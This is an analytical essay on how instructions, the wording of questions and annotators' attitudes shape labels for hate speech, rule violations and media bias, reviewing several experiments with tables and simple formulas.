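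The researchers then tried changing what annotators knew. They took 1,351 tweets from the two collections and had people on Mechanical Turk say whether each one was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The 110 people in the control group saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw its likely dialect, as estimated by software, and 81 saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Five people in each group labeled each tweet. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

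| Information about the author | Offensive to you | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| **Likely dialect** | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| **Likely race** | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All these reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on personal offense. The researchers tested average scores, counting "maybe" as half a "yes". Learning the author's likely race cut personal offense by a third, which is striking because the question asked about the annotator's own reaction, with no rule to apply and no official right answer.

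It is harder to say how far the *bias* fell, because the published breakdown covers only African American English. Measuring the bias would require comparing these tweets with tweets in white-aligned English under each set of instructions. The remaining 18% doesn't measure remaining prejudice either, because the researchers deliberately included tweets that earlier annotators had found toxic, and some of these would presumably offend people no matter who wrote them.

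The comparison is also weaker than one that randomly assigns annotators from a fixed pool. Sap and colleagues used different people in each group and don't say that they assigned them at random, though the groups were similar in race, with between 72% and 77% of each identifying as white. Annotators could label as many tweets as they liked, and those in the race group averaged about 83 each, so a few unusually tolerant people who labeled many tweets could have changed the percentages.

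Besides giving a fact about the author, the treatment's instructions also explained that certain words are harmless in African American English or when Black people use them, which amounts to a small guideline. Annotators could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see, and the researchers mention that annotators may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced.

Both sides can cite this experiment. Annotators who didn't know who was speaking made their own assumption, and it affected their labels. But a few sentences of instruction changed many of those labels, so the assumption was not much like a settled opinion. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) warns that information about an author can also trigger a latent bias and make labels harsher. Labels in this experiment became less harsh on average, though some annotators could have become harsher.

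### How opinions survive instructions

There are at least four ways in which an opinion could survive written instructions, and defenders of rules have a reply to each.

*Annotators may not take in the guidelines.* Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues recruited 1,228 people, and 371 of them (30%) failed checks of whether they had understood a short definition. The checks included two blatant examples of hate speech and one purely informational post. Some of these people were probably not paying attention at all, but a project without such checks would have kept their labels.

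Keeping the rules on screen, testing annotators and dropping those who fail are easy and sensible steps, but they aren't enough to keep annotators' opinions out of the labels. Stereotypes still predicted labels after the researchers had removed those 371 people, and participants in the German experiment had the definition above every tweet. The high agreement in Röttger's guidelines group also suggests that most of its members did read the rules.

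*The rules may have gaps.* Researchers can try to find and fill them. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a project on anti-autistic language in which annotators discussed their disagreements over several rounds, and the researchers rewrote their definitions in the fourth. The discussions helped improve the guidelines, but they also showed that more than half of the sentences that were hard to label needed more context. A rule for missing context, such as "assume the speaker isn't autistic", would make the labels more consistent, but the assumption could still be false.

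*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it lists the sources of disagreement. The remedy is better guidelines when categories overlap, better data when annotators have too little information to judge, and a different task when the response format stops them from expressing what they think. The experiment with dialect and race fits this scheme well, because part of what helped was information about the particular tweet, which a general rulebook wouldn't have contained.

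*The rules may contain vague terms.* Ross and colleagues give the example of "the refugees will live off our money". This is a generalization and perhaps unfair, but the usual definitions don't clearly include or exclude it. An annotator who worries about immigration may consider it a legitimate complaint, while one who doesn't may consider it an attack.

The reply is strongest here, because whoever writes the rules can replace a vague term with a list of cases, and Röttger's detailed guidelines and the German building codes both show how much that can help. But the replacement sometimes needs as much interpretation as the original term. Sang and Stanton had experts break hate speech down into 39 statements. Annotators can check "This post threatens violence toward a specific group" fairly easily, but two annotators with different politics could disagree about "This post criticizes people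 unfairly." When 170 people used these statements, their answers still varied with traits such as age and personality, although they judged only one hateful post and one neutral one.

Detailed instructions may also help less on some subjects than on others. Wessel and colleagues cite earlier work on media bias in which agreement among annotators stayed low even with clear guidelines.

*Annotators may read the instructions selectively.* Someone who dislikes the group a post targets may notice the exception for political criticism, while a member of that group may notice the clause on dehumanizing language. Both are following the rules as they see them. This kind of influence would be the hardest to remove, because adding rules also gives annotators more clauses to choose from.

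The evidence for this view is mostly indirect. Sang and Stanton summarize a study by Roussos and Dovidio in which people with stronger anti-Black prejudice tended to invoke free speech when the target of hate speech was Black. The target's race also affected the judgments of people with little prejudice, who saw the same act as less protected when the target was Black than when the target was white. But the participants were judging whether speech was protected, not labeling posts under guidelines.

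Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues suggest a mechanism that could produce something similar among annotators. They note that people often judge an argument by their emotional reaction to it, and expect this to happen most when the task is ambiguous. If that is right, clearer rules would weaken selective reading as well as close gaps. The experiments described here did not record which clause an annotator relied on, so they do not directly measure how common selective reading is.

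Training is the usual remedy proposed for selective reading, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Before their main experiment, Ross and colleagues had six researchers who knew the standard definitions label their tweets, and the six reached an alpha of only .38. Sang and Stanton cite a kappa of 0.46 between professional content moderators. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports earlier work that found similar biases in experts and crowd workers and therefore called for better training. The trained annotators behind HateCheck and HateDay agreed far more, but their posts were also much easier to label. Expertise is also different from training. The six researchers knew several definitions but had no common rulebook, so their poor agreement is weak evidence about what practice with a single set of detailed guidelines would achieve.

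Higher agreement after training wouldn't prove that opinions had lost their influence. For *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labeled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Party affiliation significantly affected how they classified the subject of a comment, but not whether they thought someone had been vaccinated or regretted it. Yet the subject task had the highest agreement of the three (a kappa of 0.51), and Democrats agreed with Republicans on it about as well as with independents. A project that monitored only kappa would have missed the influence of party.

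## The view that the kind of question decides the label

Balagopalan and colleagues found that people often judge that something has a feature, such as obscene language in a comment, without judging that it breaks a rule against that feature. In all four settings they tried, there were more violations when annotators labeled features than when they judged directly whether the rule was broken. The dispute between rules and opinions assumes, by contrast, that the choice of question doesn't affect the label.

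If this view is right, a developer could know the exact rules and who the annotators are, and still misjudge how strict a model will be by overlooking the wording of the question the annotators answered.

### Four invented rules

The researchers wrote four short codes after looking at real dress codes, school meal policies, apartment pet rules and forum guidelines. Each code forbids three features, and having any one of them is a violation. The last column shows how much higher the violation rate was, on average, with feature labels than with verdict labels, in percentage points.

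| Setting | Forbidden features | Excess violations |
|---|---|---|
| **Clothing** | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 |
| **Meals** | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 |
| **Pets** | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 |
| **Comments** | Negative remarks about race, religion or another sensitive trait; a threat; obscene language | Under 8 |

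The researchers avoided features that call for expert knowledge or guesses about someone's intentions, which is why the dress code doesn't mention "sexually provocative" clothes. They kept features that people could reasonably dispute, such as how big a dog must be to count as large.

For each code, they took 2,000 photographs or comments from existing datasets, choosing ones that arguably had at least one forbidden feature. Borderline cases are therefore more common than in, for example, an ordinary day's forum comments. In each condition, 20 Mechanical Turk workers in the US or Canada labeled each object.

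After saying whether an object broke the code, people in the verdict condition marked which of the three features justified their answer. So both groups answered questions about features, but only the verdict group knew what the features were for.

The researchers worked out the feature group's verdicts by formula. If $f_{i1}$, $f_{i2}$ and $f_{i3}$ are person $i$'s answers about an object (1 for yes, 0 for no), then her implied verdict and the object's overall label are

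$$v_i = \max(f_{i1}, f_{i2}, f_{i3}), \qquad \text{label} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} v_i$$

In an invented example, 20 people in the feature condition see a photograph of a big, shaggy, placid dog. Seven say it is large, four say it isn't well groomed, and one says it looks aggressive. Two people say it is both large and badly groomed, and nobody else reports more than one feature, so $7 + 4 + 1 - 2 = 10$ people report at least one. The label is 50% "violation", although no single feature comes close to a majority. Another 20 people read the pet code, and six say the dog breaks it, which gives a label of 30%.

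Assignment to conditions was less controlled than in Röttger's experiment. The researchers released batches of work for each condition one after another, and blocked anyone who had worked in one condition from joining another in the same setting. People could also label many objects or only a few. The groups came from the same source, but people were not randomly assigned to conditions. The researchers report that demographic differences don't explain the result, though they had age and gender for only some participants.

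### How far the labels differed

The headline differences are about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 points for meals and pets. These are averages of absolute differences, so they ignore direction, and chance inflates them. Groups of only 20 often differ by 10 points or more on a contested object even when they answer the same question. Many objects were less contested, but a 10-point average could still include a lot of noise.

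The figures in the table are better evidence because they keep the direction of each difference and because chance errors largely cancel out over 2,000 objects. They show a clear gap in every setting (p < .0001) and a large one for meals and pets.

The researchers also tested each object separately. The two conditions differed significantly on 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments. Among meals the researchers called contentious, meaning that at least 20% of the feature group's implied verdicts differed from the majority, the figure rose to 63.32%.

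A test like this can wrongly flag up to 5% of objects when the conditions don't differ, so the 3.5% for comments isn't evidence of a difference by itself. Contentious objects usually differ more, but the figure for uncontentious comments was 4.91%, so the figure for contentious ones must have been below 3.5%. However, 20 people per condition is too few to detect moderate differences, such as a drop from ten "violation" labels to five. For comments, the setting closest to hate speech, the experiment therefore found a modest average shift but couldn't attribute it to particular comments.

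The researchers checked three simpler explanations.

What counts as "high skin exposure" may depend on the setting, such as an office or a party, and only the verdict group knew which setting to imagine. So the researchers added a condition in which the feature questions came with a phrase of context, for instance that they wanted to know whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The answers still differed significantly from verdict labels, and for meals and pets the context made no significant difference to the feature labels. For comments, mentioning that the text should be "respectful" raised the share of objects with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

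People in the verdict condition might have answered differently if they had considered the features before giving a verdict. When the researchers changed the question order, the verdicts didn't change significantly.

*Wording.* "Violation" is a negative word. Asking about "compliance" instead made no significant difference either.

The researchers ran the last two checks only on subsamples, so they could have missed small effects. They would have been much less likely to miss an effect of 15 to 20 points.

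### Why verdicts might be more lenient

The researchers suggest that people give the object the benefit of the doubt. People may worry more about false accusations when they give verdicts than when they answer factual questions, because a wrong verdict may harm someone rather than merely misdescribe the world.

Suppose that an annotator thinks there is a probability $q$ that a dog is large enough to count. If a wrong yes costs $a$ and a wrong no costs $b$, she does best to say yes when

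$$q > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If both mistakes seem equally bad, she says yes whenever she is more than 50% sure. If a wrong accusation seems twice as bad as a missed violation, she needs to be more than 67% sure. At 60%, she would call the dog large when describing it but would not say it broke the rule when judging it. This would explain why the gap was usually widest in close cases.

Fear of making a wrongful accusation doesn't explain so well why the gap was smallest for clothing and comments, where a verdict goes against an identifiable wearer or writer, and large for meals, where people judge only the food. The settings differ in other ways too, so this isn't decisive. In *Study*, an MIT news article by Zewe, lead author Aparna Balagopalan says the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". One test would be to vary the penalty. If this fear produces the leniency, people should be more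 lenient when a bad verdict means the owner loses the dog than when it means a reminder about grooming.

Another possibility is that annotators consider a rule's purpose as well as its text. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that both reliably predict judgments of violation, and that language models resemble people in this respect. Someone who thinks the pet code exists to prevent trouble in small apartments might accept a placid dog even though it is plainly large.

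The wording of the codes may have encouraged this. *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*, a summary from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, describes the pet question as whether dogs were "fit to be in an apartment". The paper itself describes a dog that breaks the code as "unsuitable for apartment living" and a meal that breaks its code as "unfit to be served". If participants saw similar wording, some probably judged suitability directly. Meals and pets are also the two settings with the largest gaps, so this explanation seems at least as plausible as fear of wrongful accusation.

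But the verdict group reported fewer forbidden features as well as fewer violations. Purpose alone can't explain the difference in features, because a person who excuses a large dog for being placid should still report that it is large.

Perhaps people adjusted their account of the facts to suit their verdict. Psychologists have found that people judging complicated legal cases come to interpret ambiguous evidence in favor of the conclusion they are forming. Balagopalan and colleagues doubt that this happened here, because their rules were simple and participants gave their verdict and reasons on one screen. They also note that they compared different people and didn't observe anyone changing their mind. That last point is weak, because the comparison can't show how people in the verdict group reached their answers. Someone who has just answered "no violation" and must now mark the features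 that justify that answer has an obvious reason to mark none.

### Three chances to say yes

There is also a more mechanical explanation. A single yes to any of three questions produces a violation, so stray answers add up. If an object has none of the forbidden features and people wrongly report each one with probability $e$, independently, the share of implied violations is

$$1 - (1-e)^3$$

At an error rate of 5%, that is 14%, and at 10%, it is 27%. People who answer a single question about the violation, with the same error rates, would report 5% and 10%. The gaps of 9 and 17 points are close to those the researchers found, and they arise without any difference in how people think about facts and rules.

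The comparison of individual features is the best reply to this objection. For 11 of the 12 features, people in the feature condition said yes more often than people in the verdict condition. No formula enters into that comparison, and random errors at the same rate would have affected both groups equally. If each feature were equally likely to go either way, a result this lopsided in that direction would occur about 0.3% of the time. (This overstates the evidence somewhat, since the same people answered about all three features of an object.)

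So adding up can't be the whole explanation, but it may still account for much of the gap's size. Suppose that 10% of the feature group and 6% of the verdict group report each feature, again independently. The formula then gives 27% and 17%, so a four-point difference on each feature becomes a ten-point difference overall. Careless answers may also have been rarer in the verdict group, because a mistaken yes about a feature looks odd beside "no violation". That task took longer, too, and paid slightly more.

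Two fairly simple tests could separate the explanations. Researchers could apply the formula to the verdict group's own feature answers. If the result matched that group's verdicts, the leniency would come from how people see the features. If the formula still gave more violations than the verdicts did, people would be noticing features and then excusing them. Researchers could also use a code with only one forbidden feature, so that nothing can add up across features, or a code that an object breaks only by having all three features. Under the three-feature code, missed features would make the formula more lenient, while the benefit of the doubt should still make verdicts more lenient.

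The word "and" could also matter. The paper states that any one feature is enough, but its summaries of the codes join the three features with "and". If participants saw the same wording, some may have thought a dog had to be large, badly groomed *and* aggressive.

AI models show a similar pattern. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues had six models judge 500 conversations against a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's specification for how its models should behave (*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, 2026). Each model's judgments changed significantly on 65% to 79% of the rules depending on whether it saw the rule alone or within the full set, and almost all of these changes were toward leniency in the full set. For example, when Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only a rule against regulated advice, it found that a reply recommending melatonin for a ten-year-old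 broke the rule, but it found no violation when it saw the full set.

When the models judged every rule and the whole set in a single response, their overall verdicts almost always matched their rule-by-rule judgments. The leniency therefore came from how they read each rule, not from how they combined the results, much as the feature comparison suggests for people. But the full-set verdict disagreed with the separate judgments in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Occasional wrong answers would cause some of this increase, since each extra question is another chance to say yes. Both procedures asked about violations, so the models became more lenient without any switch from factual questions to verdicts.

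### Models trained on the two kinds of label

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels, using ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT for text. Each model learned to predict the violation and the three features together. They tested the models on held-out objects, using people's verdict labels as the correct answers.

Models trained on feature labels were less accurate in all four settings and produced more false positives, flagging objects that people in the verdict condition had passed. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

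For comments, switching ALBERT from feature labels to verdict labels improved accuracy by 5.54%, while keeping the feature labels and replacing ALBERT with a larger model, BERT, improved it by 2.12%. But the results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, and for some models the drop in accuracy from using feature labels wasn't statistically significant in a paired test.

These comparisons to label noise give a sense of scale, but they are slightly misleading because random errors tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, while errors that usually go in one direction don't. If the developer collected ten times as many feature labels, the result would be a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. However, errors that usually go in one direction can be easier to correct. The researchers told Zewe they wanted to try fine-tuning a feature-trained model on a small number of verdict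 labels.

The test also favors verdict labels because it grades models against verdicts, which a model trained on verdicts should be better at predicting. If the researchers had graded the same models against feature labels, the verdict-trained ones would presumably have looked too lenient. The experiment shows that the difference between the labels carries over into models, but not that the stricter models were wrong, which depends on whether people's verdicts are the right standard.

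### Applying a rule by formula or judging a violation

Balagopalan and colleagues argue that people's judgments about whether a rule was broken are usually the right labels, because an automated system is meant to reproduce the judgments people would reach. They point out that juries don't usually report their factual findings before giving a verdict, and that US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons. But they leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first and then apply logic, or to give a judgment and then justify it.

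The case for the formula is stronger when a rule is complicated. *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering* (Saeidi, Yazdani and Vlachos, 2021) split government policies into yes/no questions and combined the answers with AND, OR and NOT. On policies they hadn't seen in training, models that answered the separate questions reached an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.44 for models that predicted the verdict directly. Human annotators also worked faster and agreed more when they answered the separate questions, though there were only two of them and both were co-authors of the paper. They could also answer "not enough information", whereas Balagopalan's participants had to say yes or no. If a claim for housing benefit leaves out the date of a move, for example, the method shows exactly what is missing.

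Saeidi and colleagues used conflicts between the formula and an annotator's direct verdict as a check on quality. The annotators discussed these cases and sometimes changed an answer or rewrote the formula. Balagopalan and colleagues instead left the conflicts in place and measured them.

Each choice makes sense for its subject. Eligibility for housing benefit is supposed to follow from stated conditions, so a verdict that departs from them is probably a mistake. A forum with a rule against obscene language may rely on moderators to overlook a mild swear word, and then the formula is too strict. But a company might want its rule applied exactly as written and regard the moderators' leniency as an error. So choosing between formula and verdict is a value judgment, and a developer can make it without noticing. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that publishers of datasets or models disclose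 the prompts behind the labels, which would at least let others see which choice the developer made.

### Does "meets the criteria" ask for a fact?

Balagopalan and colleagues' claim that both of Röttger's approaches ask for facts is easiest to defend for his opinion prompt, which mentions no rule. The guidelines prompt is a harder case, because asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech has something in common with each of Balagopalan's conditions:

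| | Feature questions | "Meets the criteria" | Verdict question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the annotator see the standard?** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Who combines the conditions?** | The researchers | The annotator | The annotator |
| **Does the question mention a violation?** | No | No | Yes |

Whether the guidelines prompt counts as factual depends on which of these differences makes people lenient. If people are lenient because they fear accusing someone wrongly, the claim is right as long as annotators don't expect a yes to have consequences. If the difference arises because stray answers add up, the guidelines prompt belongs with the verdict question, since its annotators also gave a single overall answer.

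Ross and colleagues' German experiment suggests that people easily go from describing a tweet to judging whether it breaks a rule. When shown Twitter's rule, participants hardly distinguished between calling a tweet hate speech and wanting it banned. Calling it hate speech was therefore probably close to judging that it broke the rule, even though the question didn't mention a violation.

The claim is too broad as a description of prescriptive labeling. Röttger and colleagues define the approach by whether annotators apply one written standard, so a prescriptive project could still ask, "Does this post violate our policy?" Balagopalan's verdict condition would qualify as a loose form of prescriptive labeling, since annotators had a written code but no detailed guidelines, such as the weight at which a dog counts as large.

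That omission may matter more than the classification. People can only give the benefit of the doubt where there is some doubt, so the gap between feature and verdict labels should shrink if the code defined "large" by weight and annotators were given the dog's weight with the photograph. If the gap survived such precise rules, the kind of question would have an influence that better guidelines couldn't remove. Balagopalan and colleagues list controlled experiments on how subjective the features are as future work. Röttger's guidelines would be a good starting point. Half the annotators could be asked whether a post meets the criteria, and the other half whether it violates the policy.

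## Do attitudes matter less when instructions are tighter?

Annotators' beliefs strongly predicted their labels when Sap and colleagues asked for opinions, and Röttger's annotators nearly all gave the same labels once they had detailed guidelines. Neither study shows whether guidelines weaken the influence of attitudes, because Sap's had no strict instructions and Röttger's didn't measure attitudes. To test this, researchers would need a more exact claim and an experiment that measures the attitudes of annotators given strict instructions.

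### The claim as a regression

Tight instructions leave annotators little room for judgment, and open instructions leave a lot. The claim is that a one-point difference in attitude goes with a smaller difference in labels under tight instructions than under open ones.

Suppose researchers measure annotators' support for free speech on a scale from 1 to 5. They randomly give half the annotators an open question and the other half detailed guidelines, and record the percentage of posts that each person calls hateful. They can then fit this equation:

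$$Y = b_0 + b_1T + b_2A + b_3(T \times A) + e$$

$Y$ is the percentage of an annotator's labels that are "hateful". $T$ is 0 for open instructions and 1 for tight ones. $A$ is her attitude, measured so that the average is 0.

- $b_0$ is the percentage that an average annotator flags under open instructions.
- $b_1$ is the change in that percentage under tight instructions.
- $b_2$ is the slope on attitude under open instructions.
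- $b_3$ is the change in the slope under tight instructions. This is the interaction.
- $e$ is everything else, including the annotator's other traits and chance.

The slope under tight instructions is $b_2 + b_3$. If $b_2$ is −5 and $b_3$ is +4, the strongest supporters of free speech flag 20 percentage points fewer posts than its strongest opponents under the open question, but only 4 points fewer under the guidelines.

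The claim depends on $b_3$, which can't be inferred from $b_1$. Instructions can make all annotators more lenient without changing the slope. For example, annotators called fewer tweets offensive when told the likely race of each tweet's author, but that drop in the average doesn't show whether their attitudes mattered less.

### Why weaker correlations and higher agreement aren't enough

Studies of annotators often report correlations instead of slopes. Under any one set of instructions, the two are related by

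$$r = b \times \frac{s_A}{s_Y}$$

where $b$ is the slope and $s_A$ and $s_Y$ are the standard deviations of attitudes and labels. The correlation can therefore change when the slope doesn't. If confusing guidelines led annotators to guess more, and the spread of their labels doubled, the correlation with attitude would halve even though each point of attitude made the same difference as before.

Labels that bunch together at one end of the scale cause a different problem. Suppose strong supporters of free speech flag 40% of posts under an open question and other annotators flag 60%, and a narrower definition lowers those figures to 10% and 20%. The correlation between group and label falls from 0.20 to 0.14. But labels that vary this little tend to correlate less with everything, including age and education, so the fall isn't evidence about attitudes in particular. Under both instructions,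 the odds that other annotators flag a post are 2.25 times the odds for the free speech supporters.

This affects the slope too, since the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 10. Whether attitudes matter less here depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many labels would change with different annotators, while odds are probably better for a psychologist who wants to know whether annotators have set their views aside. It seems sensible to report both, and to check whether the tight instructions simply made one label rare.

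Agreement between annotators is an even worse measure of how much attitudes matter. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labeling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and themselves as the three trained annotators. When they clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose among the humans and between humans and models. That is good evidence that vague rules cause disagreement. But three people with identical politics could also disagree about what an unclear category includes, and a clearer codebook would help them agree too.

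The annotators in Röttger's guidelines group agreed closely, which limits how strongly their labels could have varied with their attitudes. But this doesn't show that attitudes mattered less than in his opinion group, because the disagreement there may have had little to do with any attitude a researcher could measure.

### The content of a definition and its length

Wessel and colleagues came closer to testing this because they varied the instructions and measured attitudes in the same experiment. Each of their 354 US participants read six news articles from a set of 300 and rated each one for four kinds of bias, for a total of 8,496 ratings. For each kind, participants rated how much they agreed that the article contained it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

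For each kind of bias, the researchers wrote definitions based on three different concepts from the research literature. The three for linguistic bias produced clearly different ratings of the same set of articles:

| Linguistic bias defined as | Example given to participants | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Loaded word choice** | "Police crushed a mob after midnight." | 3.77 |
| **Grammar that shifts or hides responsibility** | "Disability benefits were cut by 8%." | 3.40 |
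| **Demeaning labels for people** | "The neighborhood is being overrun by junkies." | 2.97 |

Every definition also had a short version, with one or two sentences and an example, and a long version, which added some explanation and two more examples. Length made a significant difference only for linguistic bias, where the mean was 3.50 with long definitions and 3.24 with short ones.

The concepts mattered more than the length, but their effects were also modest except for linguistic bias. In the table below, each gap is the largest difference between the mean ratings under any two concepts. (For linguistic bias, the published gap of 0.84 is slightly larger than the difference between the published means.) The third column gives the share of the variation in ratings that the choice of concept accounts for, and the last gives Krippendorff's alpha among people who had the same definition.

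| Kind of bias | Largest gap, people | Variation explained | Largest gap, four language models | Alpha, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linguistic** | 0.84 | 4.4% | 1.08 to 1.47 | 0.17 |
| **Gender** | 0.34 | 1.1% | 0.06 to 0.96 | 0.11 |
| **Political** | 0.19 | 0.3% | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.56 |
| **Context** | 0.21 | 0.4% | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.18 |

("Context" bias covers things like leaving out relevant facts.)

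The weak effect of length is consistent with the experiments in which detailed instructions changed a great deal, because Wessel and colleagues lengthened their definitions while trying to keep the content the same. The extra examples illustrate the same point as the first one, and the researchers deliberately left out borderline cases and examples of what doesn't count. Someone who has read that "crushed a mob" is loaded language learns little from reading that "agitators swarmed the courthouse steps" is too, and still doesn't know whether one such phrase in a long article is enough for the label to apply.

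The full rules for building entrances set a maximum curb height of 2 cm. Adding that limit takes a few words and closes a gap in the rules, while adding another photograph of a staircase would make them longer without closing any gap. So a guideline's length is a poor measure of how tight it is. The media bias experiment also suggests this, since agreement was only slightly higher with long definitions (alpha of 0.40) than with short ones (0.35).

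The three concepts don't range from open to tight either. Annotators look for different things under each one, and an article can contain many loaded verbs without calling anyone a "junkie". One concept may be easier to apply than another, but the researchers chose them to differ in content and matched them in length, style and number of examples.

Whichever definition participants received, they all responded to the statement "In my opinion, this article contains [category] bias," so the task was still descriptive labeling with a definition added. They could reopen the panel containing the definition, and did so about 21% of the time for linguistic and context bias and 6.5% of the time for gender and political bias. Since short definitions of hate speech left annotators about as divided as a request for their opinions did, there is little reason to think that any group here had tight instructions.

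The experiment therefore shows that the content of a definition changes labels much more than repeating that content does. It wasn't designed to reduce annotators' room for judgment, so it can't show whether their attitudes matter less as that room shrinks.

### How small was the effect of politics?

Wessel and colleagues report that politics had very little effect under the instructions they used. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative) and answered two questions about gender attitudes. The researchers then ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a chosen limit. For all four kinds of bias, the effects of political orientation and gender attitude were within 0.10 points of zero on the six-point rating scale.

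The paper doesn't give the unit of attitude to which the limit applies, and this matters a good deal:

| If the limit of 0.10 is for | Largest possible gap between the two ends of the political scale |
|---|---|
| **One point on the political scale** | 0.70 |
| **One standard deviation (2.28 points)** | 0.31 |
| **The whole scale** | 0.10 |

A regression coefficient normally describes a one-unit change, so the first reading is the most natural unless the researchers rescaled the variable. On that reading, very liberal and very conservative annotators could differ by up to 0.70 points, though the true gap may be far smaller. A gap of 0.70 would be close to the largest effect of any definition in the experiment and well above the largest effects for gender, political and context bias. The researchers predicted that attitudes would matter less than concepts, but on this reading the published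 limit supports that prediction only for linguistic bias, and only narrowly.

Political orientation could also affect ratings in opposite directions that largely cancel when researchers average over all the articles, which came from 39 outlets across the political spectrum. If conservatives rated left-leaning articles half a point more biased than liberals did, and right-leaning ones half a point less, the overall slope would be zero. Sap and colleagues found a similar reversal among conservative annotators, between anti-Black posts and swearing. Testing whether the effect of political orientation depends on the outlet's leaning would settle this, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

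Even so, the result does not fit well with the idea that annotators rely on their politics wherever their instructions leave room for judgment. There was plenty of such room. Among people given the same definition, overall alpha was 0.39, and two of them typically differed by 1.36 points on the same article. A general political tilt can explain little of this disagreement. At the full 0.10 per point of the political scale, it would account for about 2% of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5, as the published effect sizes imply. The participants were also politically mixed, yet they agreed most about political bias, where one would expect them to disagree.

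Annotators could also disagree for other reasons. Some people avoid the ends of a rating scale, and annotators who felt confident gave more extreme ratings. People may also set different thresholds for how many loaded words make an article biased, and those thresholds may have little to do with how they vote. Some of the disagreement must be carelessness, since the average reading time fell from 176 seconds for the first article to 104 for the last. Wessel and colleagues point out that they can't separate this sort of noise from real differences in judgment, because nobody rated the same article twice.

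If much of the room for judgment had nothing to do with politics, tighter instructions could remove most of the disagreement but barely change how much labels vary with annotators' politics, because they varied so little with politics to begin with. The claim that attitudes matter less under tighter instructions should be easier to test with hate speech than with media bias, because attitudes are known to matter for hate speech labels when the questions are open.

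### More demanding guidelines and vaguer sentences

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues crossed politics with instructions more directly, and their results run against the claim, at least at first sight. Their annotators labeled sentences about cloning and the minimum wage under one of four guidelines, each of which required more than the last before a sentence counted as an argument. The researchers tested whether liberals and conservatives used the labels differently:

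| What annotators had to find | Political difference |
|---|---|
| **An opinionated claim** | Not significant |
| **A claim for or against the topic** | Significant (p ≤ .01) |
| **Evidence or reasoning for or against the topic** | Significant (p ≤ .0001) |
| **Evidence for or against the topic, under a stricter definition** | Significant (p ≤ .001) |

Under the three more demanding guidelines, conservatives marked more sentences as arguments than liberals did, and conservative men marked the most.

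A guideline can demand more and also leave more to the annotator, so this would be a serious problem for the claim only if "demanding" meant "tight". Deciding whether a sentence expresses an opinion takes one judgment. Deciding whether it contains evidence that bears on the minimum wage takes several, and people who disagree about the minimum wage may well disagree about what counts as evidence. The first guideline wasn't tight either, since agreement was also low under it. But there was no significant political gap under that guideline, so the disagreement seems to have come from something other than politics.

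A demanding rule can also settle a case, as one sentence in the data shows: "The White House proposed to increase minimum wages to $10.10." Under the third guideline, the liberal man and woman who labeled it said it wasn't an argument, while the conservative man and woman said it was an argument in support. Under the fourth, which required evidence, all four annotators rejected it. A proposal plainly isn't evidence, but with one annotator from each group, this is only an illustration.

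The statistics are also weaker than they look. A significant gap under one guideline and a non-significant gap under another don't show that the two gaps differ significantly. Suppose the gap is 6 percentage points under one guideline and 3 under another, each with a standard error of 2. Only the first is significant, but the 3-point difference between them has a standard error of 2.8 and could easily be chance. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues plotted the interaction but tested the political gap separately within each guideline. Their tests also treated every label as independent, though each annotator supplied about ten. Under the second and third guidelines, annotators had to say which side an argument was on, so part of the gap there may reflect disagreement about sides rather than about whether the sentence was an argument.

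*Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) kept the instructions fixed and instead varied how much the text left open. About 2,000 people in the Netherlands and another 2,000 in the United States read sentences about what a party had said and chose whether, according to the sentence, the party was in favor, against, or took no stance. They could also answer "don't know". Some people read a specific sentence, such as one in which Republicans say that immigration should be made more difficult. Others read a vague one, such as one in which Republicans say that many immigrants are crossing the border. The researchers expected annotators whose politics were far from the party's to make more mistakes, especially with the vague sentences.

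Overall, political distance made almost no difference to how often people were right. Its interaction with vagueness was small and inconsistent. In the Netherlands, the interaction was about 10 percentage points and appeared only when the researchers counted "no stance" as the single correct answer for vague sentences. In the United States, it was about 5 points and appeared only under a more lenient scoring that the researchers added after registering their plan. The paper is unclear about the direction of the effect. It describes the Dutch result as in the predicted direction, but also says that people far from the party were *less* likely to be wrong, which is the opposite of the prediction. The researchers call the evidence mixed, which seems fair.

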